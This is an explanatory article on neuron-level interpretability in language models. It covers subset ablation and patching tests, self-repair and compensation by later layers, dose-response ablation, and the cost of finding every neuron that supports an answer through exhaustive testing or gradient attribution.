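Researchers often present a whole group of neurons as the explanation of an answer without testing its parts. A prominent example is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, as do Shilov and colleagues. He describes the essay as informal and offers as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable, so researchers can study them directly instead of first translating them into learned features.

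In the demonstration, the language model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. According to Yavuz, removing an 18-neuron "Lion King" group changes the answer to "Simba" and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

The comparison with random neurons is good evidence that the group matters to this answer, but it doesn't establish that all 18 neurons matter or that no other group could have the same effect. Yavuz also notes that the essay doesn't explain how Cammarata chose the group's size or removed the neurons, and that it gives no results for parts of the group.

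Even if the 18 neurons contributed equally and independently, removing just one would have very little effect. A probability of 0.91 corresponds to log odds of 2.3, and a probability of 0.24 to log odds of −1.2. Each neuron's share of the difference would be about 0.19, so removing one would lower the probability of "Scar" from 0.91 to 0.89. An experimenter would have to remove about 12 neurons to lower it to 0.5.

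According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron could do something else in combination with others. Subset tests address this worry only for combinations within the group that the experimenter has chosen.

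### Patching every subset of 12 neurons

Qwen3-32B didn't fit in the GPU memory available to Yavuz, who instead built a similar test for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The questions require two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz calls Simba the bridge and the whole sequence a chain.

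The three models answered nearly all the single-step questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions. When they failed, they usually gave the bridge as the answer. For each model, Yavuz kept the chains in which it got both steps and the full question right, with a margin of at least 1 for the answer over the bridge. This left 11 chains each for Qwen and Llama and 10 for Gemma.

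For each model and chain, Yavuz looked for neurons that could change the answer to the bridge. The source prompt for patching was the first-step question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz chose the six neurons with the largest measured effects, added the next six according to a gradient estimate, and patched every subset of the 12. Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if patching made the model prefer the bridge.

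| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chains that flip when all 12 neurons are patched | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Chains in which the generated text then starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Smallest flipping subset on the Lion King chain | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Median size of the smallest flipping subset, over all flipped chains | 4 | 2 | 2 |
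| Flipped chains with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Effect of a subset relative to the sum of its single-neuron effects (fitted slope) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

No chain required all 12 neurons, and in eight of the 28 flipped chains a single neuron was enough. Patching 12 random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer, although Yavuz drew only one random set for each chain.

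On the Lion King chain, the effect grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons. The choice of neurons also mattered. Of the 495 possible sets of four among Qwen's 12 candidates, the strongest flip the answer, but the typical set has a weaker effect. An experimenter who patched four at random could easily conclude that the group doesn't control the answer.

These results show how few neurons an experimenter has to patch to change the answer, not how many normally support the original one. If patching four of the twelve neurons changes "Scar" to "Simba", those four are enough to change the answer, but the other eight may still contribute to "Scar" in the unpatched model. A few neurons may be enough partly because the bridge is already a strong alternative to the original answer, as the models' usual mistakes suggest.

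In a typical chain, patching also raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. Some of this effect doesn't depend on the bridge. When Yavuz patched the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still typically fell by 85–92%, though this varied widely between chains. A flip therefore reflects both damage to the old answer and support for the new one, and different neurons may be responsible for each.

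### Why a narrow margin produces interchangeable subsets

Disturbing either of two subsets that share no neurons can flip the model's answer if the neurons' effects add up and the model was already close to changing its answer. Finding two such subsets therefore does not by itself establish redundancy.

Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 when patched. If the clean margin is 2, patching any five flips the answer, so the group contains two non-overlapping sets of five that each flip it. If the clean margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, but the neurons look interchangeable only when the margin is small.

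The general condition follows from adding the effects of two separate subsets $A$ and $B$. Let $m_0$ be the clean margin. If effects are additive and each subset flips the answer, then

$$\Delta(A \cup B) = \Delta(A) + \Delta(B) > 2m_0$$

If no neuron in the group works against the flip, the whole group's effect must therefore be more than twice the clean margin.

Yavuz's results depend on the margin as expected. Thirteen of the 15 flipped chains with a clean margin below 4 had flipping subsets with no neuron in common, compared with only four of the 13 flipped chains with a larger margin. The full group failed to flip four chains, all with clean margins of at least 4.6, and no smaller subset flipped them either. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results and treats the comparison as exploratory. Different margins also come from different questions, so other differences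 between the questions could contribute to the pattern.

Addition doesn't explain everything, however. On the seven chains that met the entry requirements for all three models, the full group in Gemma had a median effect of 1.80 times the clean margin. So at most three of these chains can have had an effect above twice the clean margin, yet five had separate flipping subsets. In at least two chains, either the subsets did more on their own than they added to the full group, or some of the 12 neurons worked against the flip.

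Diminishing returns are the more likely reason, because Yavuz selected the neurons for their ability to lower the margin. The fitted slopes of 0.78 to 0.83 support this. The sum of the single-neuron effects, scaled by these slopes, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, so the neurons' effects were almost additive, with some overlap.

Yavuz rarely detected this overlap in individual pairs, finding a clear interaction in only 22 of 2,112. To count as clear, an interaction had to depart from additivity by at least three times the numerical noise, a threshold that could reach 1.5 logits. Smaller interactions can add up across a group without any pair crossing that threshold. If each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 alone, but all 12 together lower it by only 9.6, the missing 2.4 averages less than 0.04 for each of the 66 pairs. Testing pairs would suggest that the neurons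 are independent, even though their combined effect is a fifth smaller than the sum of their individual effects.

Yavuz used the margin to identify the separate flipping subsets and didn't check what text they led the models to generate. Yavuz did check four of the four-neuron subsets for the Lion King chain in Qwen, and all four made the model answer "Simba". But all four contained the same two neurons, which may be harder to replace than the others in this case.

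### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Some of the apparent conflict arises because, when neurons overlap, removing the first one has little effect but inserting the first one has a large effect. The "an" results show both. Starting from an empty group, adding the layer-14 neuron lowers the KL divergence by 3.88, adding the layer-5 neuron lowers it by another 0.61, and adding the remaining four lowers it by only 0.01. When neurons are inserted, the "an" group therefore resembles Yavuz's groups, in which a few neurons often produce most of the effect.

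The choice of metric widens the gap. Shilov and colleagues used KL divergence, which barely changes when the first neurons are lost if the model is confident, whereas Yavuz used the margin, which would change. But Yavuz's count of flipping subsets also has a threshold, so a neuron with a modest effect can appear decisive if the margin was already small.

The two experiments also differed in how much of the rest of the model was intact. Yavuz patched neurons in an otherwise intact model, while Shilov and colleagues had already removed almost all the other neurons in the six layers, so those neurons couldn't compensate for a missing member of the group. This makes it easier to study how the group's six neurons relate to one another, but the results may differ in the intact model. On the 8,000 "an" prompts, zeroing only the group gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing nearly all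 the neurons in the same layers gave 3.15. Removing more neurons did less damage, presumably because some of the others push the prediction in the wrong direction once the group is gone. Shilov and colleagues don't report results for the 64 subsets in the intact model.

The selection of neurons also matters. Half of each group that Yavuz tested consists of neurons with large individual effects. If other neurons fully compensate for the loss of a neuron, its individual effect is zero, and a gradient estimate can miss it too. Yavuz acknowledges that this method may overlook neurons that matter only in combination. Shilov and colleagues instead grouped neurons that often ranked highly on the same prompts, without requiring that any one of them have an effect when removed. Yavuz's groups are therefore likely to contain less redundancy than theirs, regardless of how redundant the models are overall.

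The models and tasks differ as well. A rule about articles applies in many contexts, while Yavuz's groups were closely tied to particular questions. When Yavuz applied a group to a different chain, its effect was typically 9% to 18% of the clean margin. No one has yet changed these factors one at a time. A direct comparison would remove and patch the same group against the same background, and measure both the margin and the KL divergence.

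The number of neurons needed for the original Lion King effect is also unknown. Yavuz selected separate 12-neuron groups for zero ablation, which is probably closer to what Cammarata did. Zeroing these groups in Qwen3-1.7B made the model begin its answer with the bridge in six of 11 chains, and on the Lion King chain it answered "Simba". But the counts of flipping subsets cover only patching, and nobody has published a subset test of Cammarata's 18 neurons.

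Both subset studies are preprints, and both intervene only at the last token of the prompt. A model might retrieve "Simba" earlier, while processing the film's title, and attention could then carry that information forward by a route that none of the 4,096 subsets disturbs. In both studies, the layers after the intervention also receive an altered residual stream and may respond to it, so even testing every subset can't separate what the remaining neurons were already contributing from the later layers' response.

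## How later parts of the network offset an ablation

An experimenter can separate the response of later layers from what the remaining neurons were already contributing by running the same ablation twice. In one run the later layers respond to the ablation, and in the other the experimenter holds their activations at the values from the undisturbed model. Any difference between the two losses comes from the later layers' response.

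### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the output when every other activation keeps its clean value. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change when everything after the ablated neuron can respond. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) took both definitions from causal inference. For a zero-ablated neuron, the direct effect on the margin is the loss of the neuron's direct contribution.

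Suppose that neurons A and B each add 2 to the margin and the rest of the model adds 1. A later component C subtracts a quarter of whatever A and B add together, so the clean margin is 2 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 4. The test of neuron A has four steps:

1. Run the model undisturbed and record that C subtracts 1.
2. Set A to zero and hold C at its recorded value. The margin is 0 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the direct effect is a loss of 2.
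3. Set A to zero again and let C respond. C now subtracts only 0.5, so the margin is 2.5 and the total effect is a loss of 1.5.
4. Subtract the total loss from the direct loss. The difference, 0.5, is what C offset.

Neuron B adds 2 in every run, so part of the pair's effect remains without any compensation. The table compares this arrangement with three others. Each number is the drop in the margin when later components are either held at their clean values or allowed to change in response.

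| Arrangement | Remove A, held | Remove A, free | Remove both, held | Remove both, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 2, and nothing responds | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B each add 2, and C subtracts a quarter of their sum | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B each add 2, and a backup adds 2 once either is missing | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| A and B act only through a later component, which adds 4 if either is active | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

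Later components offset the loss only in the two middle rows. In the last row, holding the later component fixed hides the pair's whole effect, because the pair has no other route to the output. A small direct effect therefore doesn't show that a neuron is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers typically had a large total effect but almost no direct effect.

The remaining members of a group can also change in response to the ablation if they are in later layers than the ablated ones, as may happen in the name-copying group. To rule this out, an experimenter would also have to hold them at their clean values.

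### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and anti-erasure neurons

Wang and colleagues found the earliest well-known case in 2022, in GPT-2 small, using the sentences in which John gives a drink to Mary. Some attention heads, which they called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads in later layers, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that, on more varied text, backup heads can also move names when no heads have been ablated, so the division between the two kinds of head is not strict.

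McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. One layer at a time, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much every layer contributed directly to the top word's logit before and after the replacement.

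When DeepMind researchers ablated an attention layer in the Chinchilla model, a later attention layer often contributed more to the top word's logit. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which lower that logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause of this compensation. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused similar compensation in GPT-2.

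Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, for example, they ablated each head in turn over a million tokens of the model's training data, using activations from unrelated text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

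In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

Part of it involved no response from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size, in a step called LayerNorm (or RMSNorm, a simpler version). An ablation usually makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no later component responds, then

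$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

If a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 and the divisor ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling offsets, on average, around 30% of a head's direct effect. The average covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most, and they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They present the estimate as a rough indication. In places they also describe it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

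Rushing and Nanda then traced some of the MLP response to individual neurons. Suppose that a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call this anti-erasure because the neuron stops erasing part of the head's output. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

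The repairing neurons also differ between prompts. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. An experimenter who wants to keep the repairing neurons' activations fixed therefore can't reuse a list of neurons from another prompt.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

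Anti-erasure suggests that later components may offset an ablation without detecting any damage. They may respond to the earlier signal in the same way before and after the ablation, while the signal gets smaller. A single ablation can't test this, because it compares only two signal strengths. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore varied the signal's strength in steps.

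The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. They then measured the margin of the correct verdict over the wrong one.

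In each model they identified a core, meaning one or two neurons that reliably supported the correct verdict on both true and false statements. Llama's core was a single neuron and the others had two each. For a core neuron with activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, they define

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x), \qquad a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

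Here $m$ is the midpoint (not the margin) and $\lambda$ is the dose. If the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and −1 on the false one, then $m = 1$ and $\Delta = -4$. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the activation at 3. A dose of 0 sets it to 1, which carries no information about which statement the model is reading. A dose of −1 sets it to −1, the partner's value, and a dose of −3 sets it to −5, beyond either natural value. Zero ablation would give a dose of −0.5 here, because the activations determine its dose and the experimenter doesn't choose it.

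Ahmad and colleagues next measure how a later neuron $r$ affects the margin at each dose. With the core already altered, they replace $r$'s activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where they have altered the core by the mirror-image amount. The resulting fall in the margin is $E_r(\lambda)$, which is positive if $r$ supports the correct verdict and negative if $r$ opposes it. The core is altered in both runs, so its own effect on the margin cancels. Unlike the direct contributions that Rushing and Nanda measured, $E_r$ includes any effect of $r$ through the layers after it.

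Between doses of −1 and +1, the results lay close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core carries no information about the statement. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through $r$, and in which direction. As the core's signal weakens, a component with a positive slope (a relay) supports the verdict less, while one with a negative slope (a counterweight) shifts towards supporting it.

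The clearest example of this offset is a neuron in Qwen's layer 27 that suppresses the word "false". Its fitted contribution is −2.95 logits in the clean model, −1.79 at a dose of 0 and −0.63 at −1, with a slope of −1.16. The measured values at the two ends are about −2.87 and −0.51. Reversing the core's signal therefore makes this neuron's contribution about 2.4 logits less harmful to the verdict, although the neuron never supports the verdict in this range. An experimenter who saw only the final margin might mistake this change for another component taking over from the core.

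### How well the straight line holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, including MLP neurons and fixed directions within attention heads and MLPs. They report that 68 follow the law, of which 52 are counterweights and 16 are relays. They counted a component as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero. This shows that the component responds to the core, but not that the response is linear. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

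The researchers fitted straight lines to three doses and tested them on two others, +0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted these results with an $R^2$ of 0.91 in Llama, 0.90 in Qwen, 0.80 in Gemma and 0.65 in Mistral. A curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the squared error, so the linear law is a good approximation to a slightly curved response. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the line no longer fits.

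This is evidence against a backup that stays inactive until the core's signal falls below a fixed level and then switches on. The evidence is weaker for individual prompts, because the fitted values are averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a component switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still rise smoothly.

LayerNorm explains little of the response. Rescaling multiplies a component's contribution by a positive number, so it can't account for the many counterweights that switched from opposition to support at higher doses. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the largest share of the response that rescaling could explain for one prominent neuron in each of three models. That share was at most 4.5%, and at most 0.6% at a dose of −1. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% is higher partly because the interventions differed. Swapping in the partner's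 activation replaces one signal with another and needn't shrink the residual stream, whereas deletion usually does. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling matters for deletion and say that their figure doesn't apply to it.

Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's write vector tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models. But the alignment predicted a component's effect in the undisturbed model about as well as it predicted the slope, so it isn't specific evidence about compensation. The same components responded in the models before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning didn't create the effect.

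### A standing response or a backup that switches on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components already oppose the core's signal before an ablation, and that the ablation merely removes this opposition. In the older view, a backup does nothing until the main component fails. The newer argument is convincing for many of the tested components, because they did push against the correct verdict in the undisturbed model.

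Not every counterweight opposes the verdict in the clean model, because the name depends only on the slope. One neuron in Mistral's layer 24 has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes about 0.002 in the clean model and 0.19 at a dose of −1. Under a single intervention, this neuron looks exactly like an idle backup that has switched on, even though its slope is constant. Another component, in one of Mistral's attention heads, already supports the verdict in the clean model and supports it more when the core's signal weakens. Both components are responsive before any intervention, even though neither opposes the verdict at that point.

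The researchers also dosed two of the name movers in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads in later layers of the published circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Five of these were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. A head that earlier researchers had identified as suppressing whichever name the model is about to predict had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Two other backup heads showed no measurable response.

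Rushing and Nanda have evidence that fits the older account better. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. They suggest that several heads can do the same task, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. A head that responds to this signal might still have a nearly straight dose response, if it did more of the task when more was left undone. The two accounts would then be hard to tell apart from the output, and would differ mainly on whether the later head was reducing support for the answer before the ablation or was inactive.

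Both processes may occur together. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the compensation after an ablation into parts that add up exactly:

$$D - H = R + B + N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution lost by ablating the heads, and $H$ is the loss that remains in the final margin. $R$ is the gain when heads known to suppress the answer suppress it less, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name triggered 0.97 logits of compensation. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32 of this, other components 0.51 and normalisation about 0.14. The 0.51 includes the effect of any MLP neurons that had been lowering the margin and now lower it less, so it isn't all new support for the answer.

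Larger models compensated less. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the point where each had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, made up for slightly more than the full loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. The smallest model's suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so there was more suppression to release.

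This makes it risky to assume that self-repair explains a weak effect in a large model, but the trend comes from one task. McGrath and colleagues found much stronger compensation in a model of 7 billion parameters when they ablated whole layers during factual recall. Ahmad and colleagues also based their law on only one true/false question, read at a single token, and seven heads in one GPT-2 circuit. They chose components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among neurons in general could be very different.

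### Disturbing one of two core neurons

Ahmad and colleagues compared partial and full perturbation of the core neuron pairs in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They dosed each neuron alone, leaving the other free, and then dosed both. In all three models, dosing both moved the later components more, on average, than dosing either alone. The table shows the average response of the components that opposed the verdict in the clean model (12 in Gemma and nine in Mistral), with true and false statements added together.

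| Model and dose | Stronger neuron alone | Weaker neuron alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, −1 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Gemma, −3 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, −7 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.89 |
| Mistral, −7 | 1.36 | 0.61 | 1.97 | 1.52 |

At a dose of −1 in Gemma, perturbing only the weaker core neuron produces 30% of the response to perturbing the pair. The two tests use the same prompts, dose and later components, and differ only in whether the other core neuron is left free, so incomplete perturbation hides the remaining 70%. The shortfall also appears in individual components inside the network, where neither the softmax nor a narrow margin can create it.

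Ahmad and colleagues attribute the gap to the signal that the free neuron still carries. Later components read the sum of everything in the residual stream, so they still receive part of the truth signal and respond only to the part that has changed.

They also report that, at low doses, perturbing both neurons together produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to perturbing each alone. They present this as a general result in the main text, but their detailed results report it only for Mistral, apparently at doses of −1 and −3. In Gemma, the joint response was smaller than the sum at every dose, and in Mistral it was also smaller by the time the dose reached −7.

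Leftover signal alone can't explain why removing both core neurons has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one. In the toy example with component C, removing A releases 0.5, removing B releases 0.5, and removing both releases exactly 1, even though the free neuron carries signal in each single test. An excess over the sum requires a response that isn't proportional. A later component might hardly react while either core neuron is intact, as in substitution, or the free core neuron might itself change. The second is possible in all three models, because the two core neurons are in different layers and the earlier one's output can affect the later one.

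Counting the components that change sides makes the combined effect look larger than averaging their responses does. At a dose of −3 in Gemma, each core neuron alone turned three of the 12 opposing components into supporters of the verdict, while both together turned ten. The average response to both neurons at that dose was smaller than the sum of the average responses to each alone, so the jump from three to ten comes largely from components crossing zero.

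A component left free to change can also hide another component's response completely. In GPT-2 small, one head in layer 11 seemed not to follow the law. Its response fell and then rose as the dose changed, and its slope wasn't reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues suspected the strong suppressing head in layer 10, whose output the layer-11 head reads and which had been left free to change. When they dosed the layer-10 head along with the name movers, the layer-11 head's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled, from −0.07 to −0.27. Their first test had disturbed too few components to show that the layer-11 head was responding to the name movers.

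Even the two-neuron cores are incomplete groups. Setting a core to its partner's values lowers the margin by 53% to 57%, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Giving the model all of the partner statement's activations would reverse the verdict and lower the margin by 200%, so the core accounts for little more than a quarter of that change. The later components' intercepts are further evidence that the cores are incomplete. Among the 47 components for which the researchers could calculate the core's share, the core typically supplied only 39% of a component's clean contribution, and the rest came from parts of the model that they had left undisturbed.

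## Why the full active group cannot be identified for every prompt

An experimenter could avoid most of these problems by disturbing every neuron that supports the answer on a given prompt, but no existing method reliably finds all of them. Testing every combination of neurons takes too long. Faster methods estimate each neuron's effect separately, so they can miss redundant neurons, whose individual effects may be close to zero.

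### What counts as active

In networks that use the ReLU function, which turns every negative input into 0, many activations are exactly 0, so it is natural to call a neuron active when its activation is nonzero. A gated neuron's activation, $\sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, is rarely exactly 0. Nearly all of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are therefore active at every token by this definition, so researchers have to choose a threshold instead.

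One approach is to keep only the most strongly activated neurons and check how well the model still predicts text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 8%, and zeroed the rest, according to the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

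Allowing the same 2.9% rise, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. In all four families of dense models, which use every MLP on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

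Even at 8%, Llama-3.1-8B would have about 36,000 active neurons at each token, compared with 257 in the Dallas circuit. A stricter limit on the loss would make the list longer. The 2.9% is also an average over many tokens, so the neurons kept could be enough for most tokens but too few for the one under study.

Firing strength is a poor guide to influence because a neuron's direct contribution also depends on its write vector. A neuron with an activation of 10 contributes nothing directly to the margin if its write vector affects both words' scores equally, while a neuron with an activation of 0.5 adds 2 if its write vector raises the margin by 4 per unit of activation.

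### The members change from prompt to prompt

*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each subject, it listed the 500 neurons in each layer with the highest mean activation at the prompt's last token. Some neurons were shared between subjects and others were specific to one. The lists rank neurons by activation, so they don't show that the neurons affecting the answer vary as much between subjects. Averaging over a whole subject also hides any differences between its questions.

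Rewording a question may matter less. Yavuz tested each 12-neuron group on other phrasings of the same two-step question, and the group's subsets kept almost the same order of strength, with typical rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. Some of this agreement arises because larger subsets tend to have larger effects under any phrasing, but that alone would give a much lower correlation. A more serious limitation is that Yavuz chose the 12 neurons using only one phrasing, so the test wouldn't detect a thirteenth neuron that began to matter under another.

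Whether a group matters can also depend on context. Shilov and colleagues describe six neurons that promote the word "each" only in the phrase "each other". After "farmers often come together to help", the model predicts "each" with a probability of 0.81. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "their".

The same neuron can also serve different functions at different tokens, so Arora and colleagues treat each combination of neuron and token position as a separate unit. A 20-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B has about 9.2 million such units. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a larger Google DeepMind model.

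### The cost of testing every combination

Suppose an experimenter works only at the last token and can run 1,000 interventions a second on Llama-3.1-8B. The speed is an assumption, but a machine ten times faster would not change the conclusion. The model has $n = 32 \times 14{,}336 = 458{,}752$ neurons, and therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \approx 1.05 \times 10^{11}$$

pairs. The table gives the time needed for one prompt.

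| What the experimenter tests | Number of interventions | Time at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every single neuron | 458,752 | 7.6 minutes |
| Every pair | 1.05 × 10¹¹ | 3.3 years |
| Every set of three | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 510,000 years |
| Every subset of 12 chosen neurons | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| Every subset of 18 chosen neurons | 262,144 | 4.4 minutes |
| Every subset of 40 chosen neurons | 1.1 × 10¹² | 35 years |

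Once the experimenter has a small group, testing all its subsets is quick, and would take less than five minutes for a group the size of Cammarata's 18 "Lion King" neurons. Deciding which neurons belong in the group takes much longer, and the experimenter has to do it again for each new prompt. Testing every single neuron on ten million prompts, the number that Shilov and colleagues used in their search, would take about 145 years.

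More computing power would make single ablations faster, but they still wouldn't reveal redundant neurons. Ranking neurons by their individual effects could place all six "an" neurons below neurons unrelated to the article. Even the three-year search through all pairs would miss a group in which any one of three neurons can produce the full effect.

An experimenter could save time by testing only the 19,900 pairs among the 200 strongest neurons, which would take 20 seconds. But ranking the neurons requires a measure of strength that doesn't overlook redundant ones.

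### Estimating effects from gradients

The usual shortcut is gradient attribution. The gradient of the margin with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the margin changes when the activation changes slightly. If the relationship were a straight line, multiplying this rate by the size of the intervention would give the exact effect:

$$m(\text{patched}) - m(\text{clean}) \approx \left(h_i^{\text{source}} - h_i^{\text{clean}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}$$

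For zero ablation, the source value is 0, so the estimated drop in the margin is the activation times the gradient. If a neuron's activation is 3 and its gradient is 0.2, zeroing it should lower the margin by about 0.6.

One forward pass computes every activation, and one backward pass computes the gradient for every neuron in the model. For zero ablation, these two passes replace 458,752 separate interventions. Estimating the effects of patching this way, which is called attribution patching (AtP), takes a second forward pass to record the source values.

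Kramár and colleagues recommend using AtP as a filter. The experimenter ranks all components by their estimated effects, then runs real interventions from the top of the list. The interventions quickly expose overestimated components. Underestimated components are a bigger problem, because the experimenter may stop long before reaching them. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of these false negatives, saturation and cancellation.

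Saturation occurs when the gradient is close to zero at the current value but a larger change would matter. Kramár and colleagues found it in attention, where the model compares vectors called queries and keys to decide how much information to take from each token. If an attention head already puts almost all its weight on one token, a tiny change in a key has almost no effect, but replacing the key could move the weight elsewhere. Their improved method, AtP\*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In Pythia-12B, this removed many false negatives among queries and keys. This correction doesn't improve the estimate for an MLP neuron whose effect passes through some other saturated component.

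Cancellation occurs when later components oppose a neuron's signal, giving its direct and indirect effects opposite signs. The counterweights that offset an ablation do this. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the margin directly and later components that respond to it subtract 2.5, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 20%, the estimate becomes 3 − 3 = 0, and the neuron drops out of the ranking.

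To reduce the problem, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 3. If only one layer of a 32-layer model carries it, the average is about 0.1, which is still well below the true 0.5 but enough to return the neuron to the ranking.

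Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the three worst false negatives that this step corrected among MLP neurons. For two of these neurons, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the size of the total effect, as expected if cancellation was responsible. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

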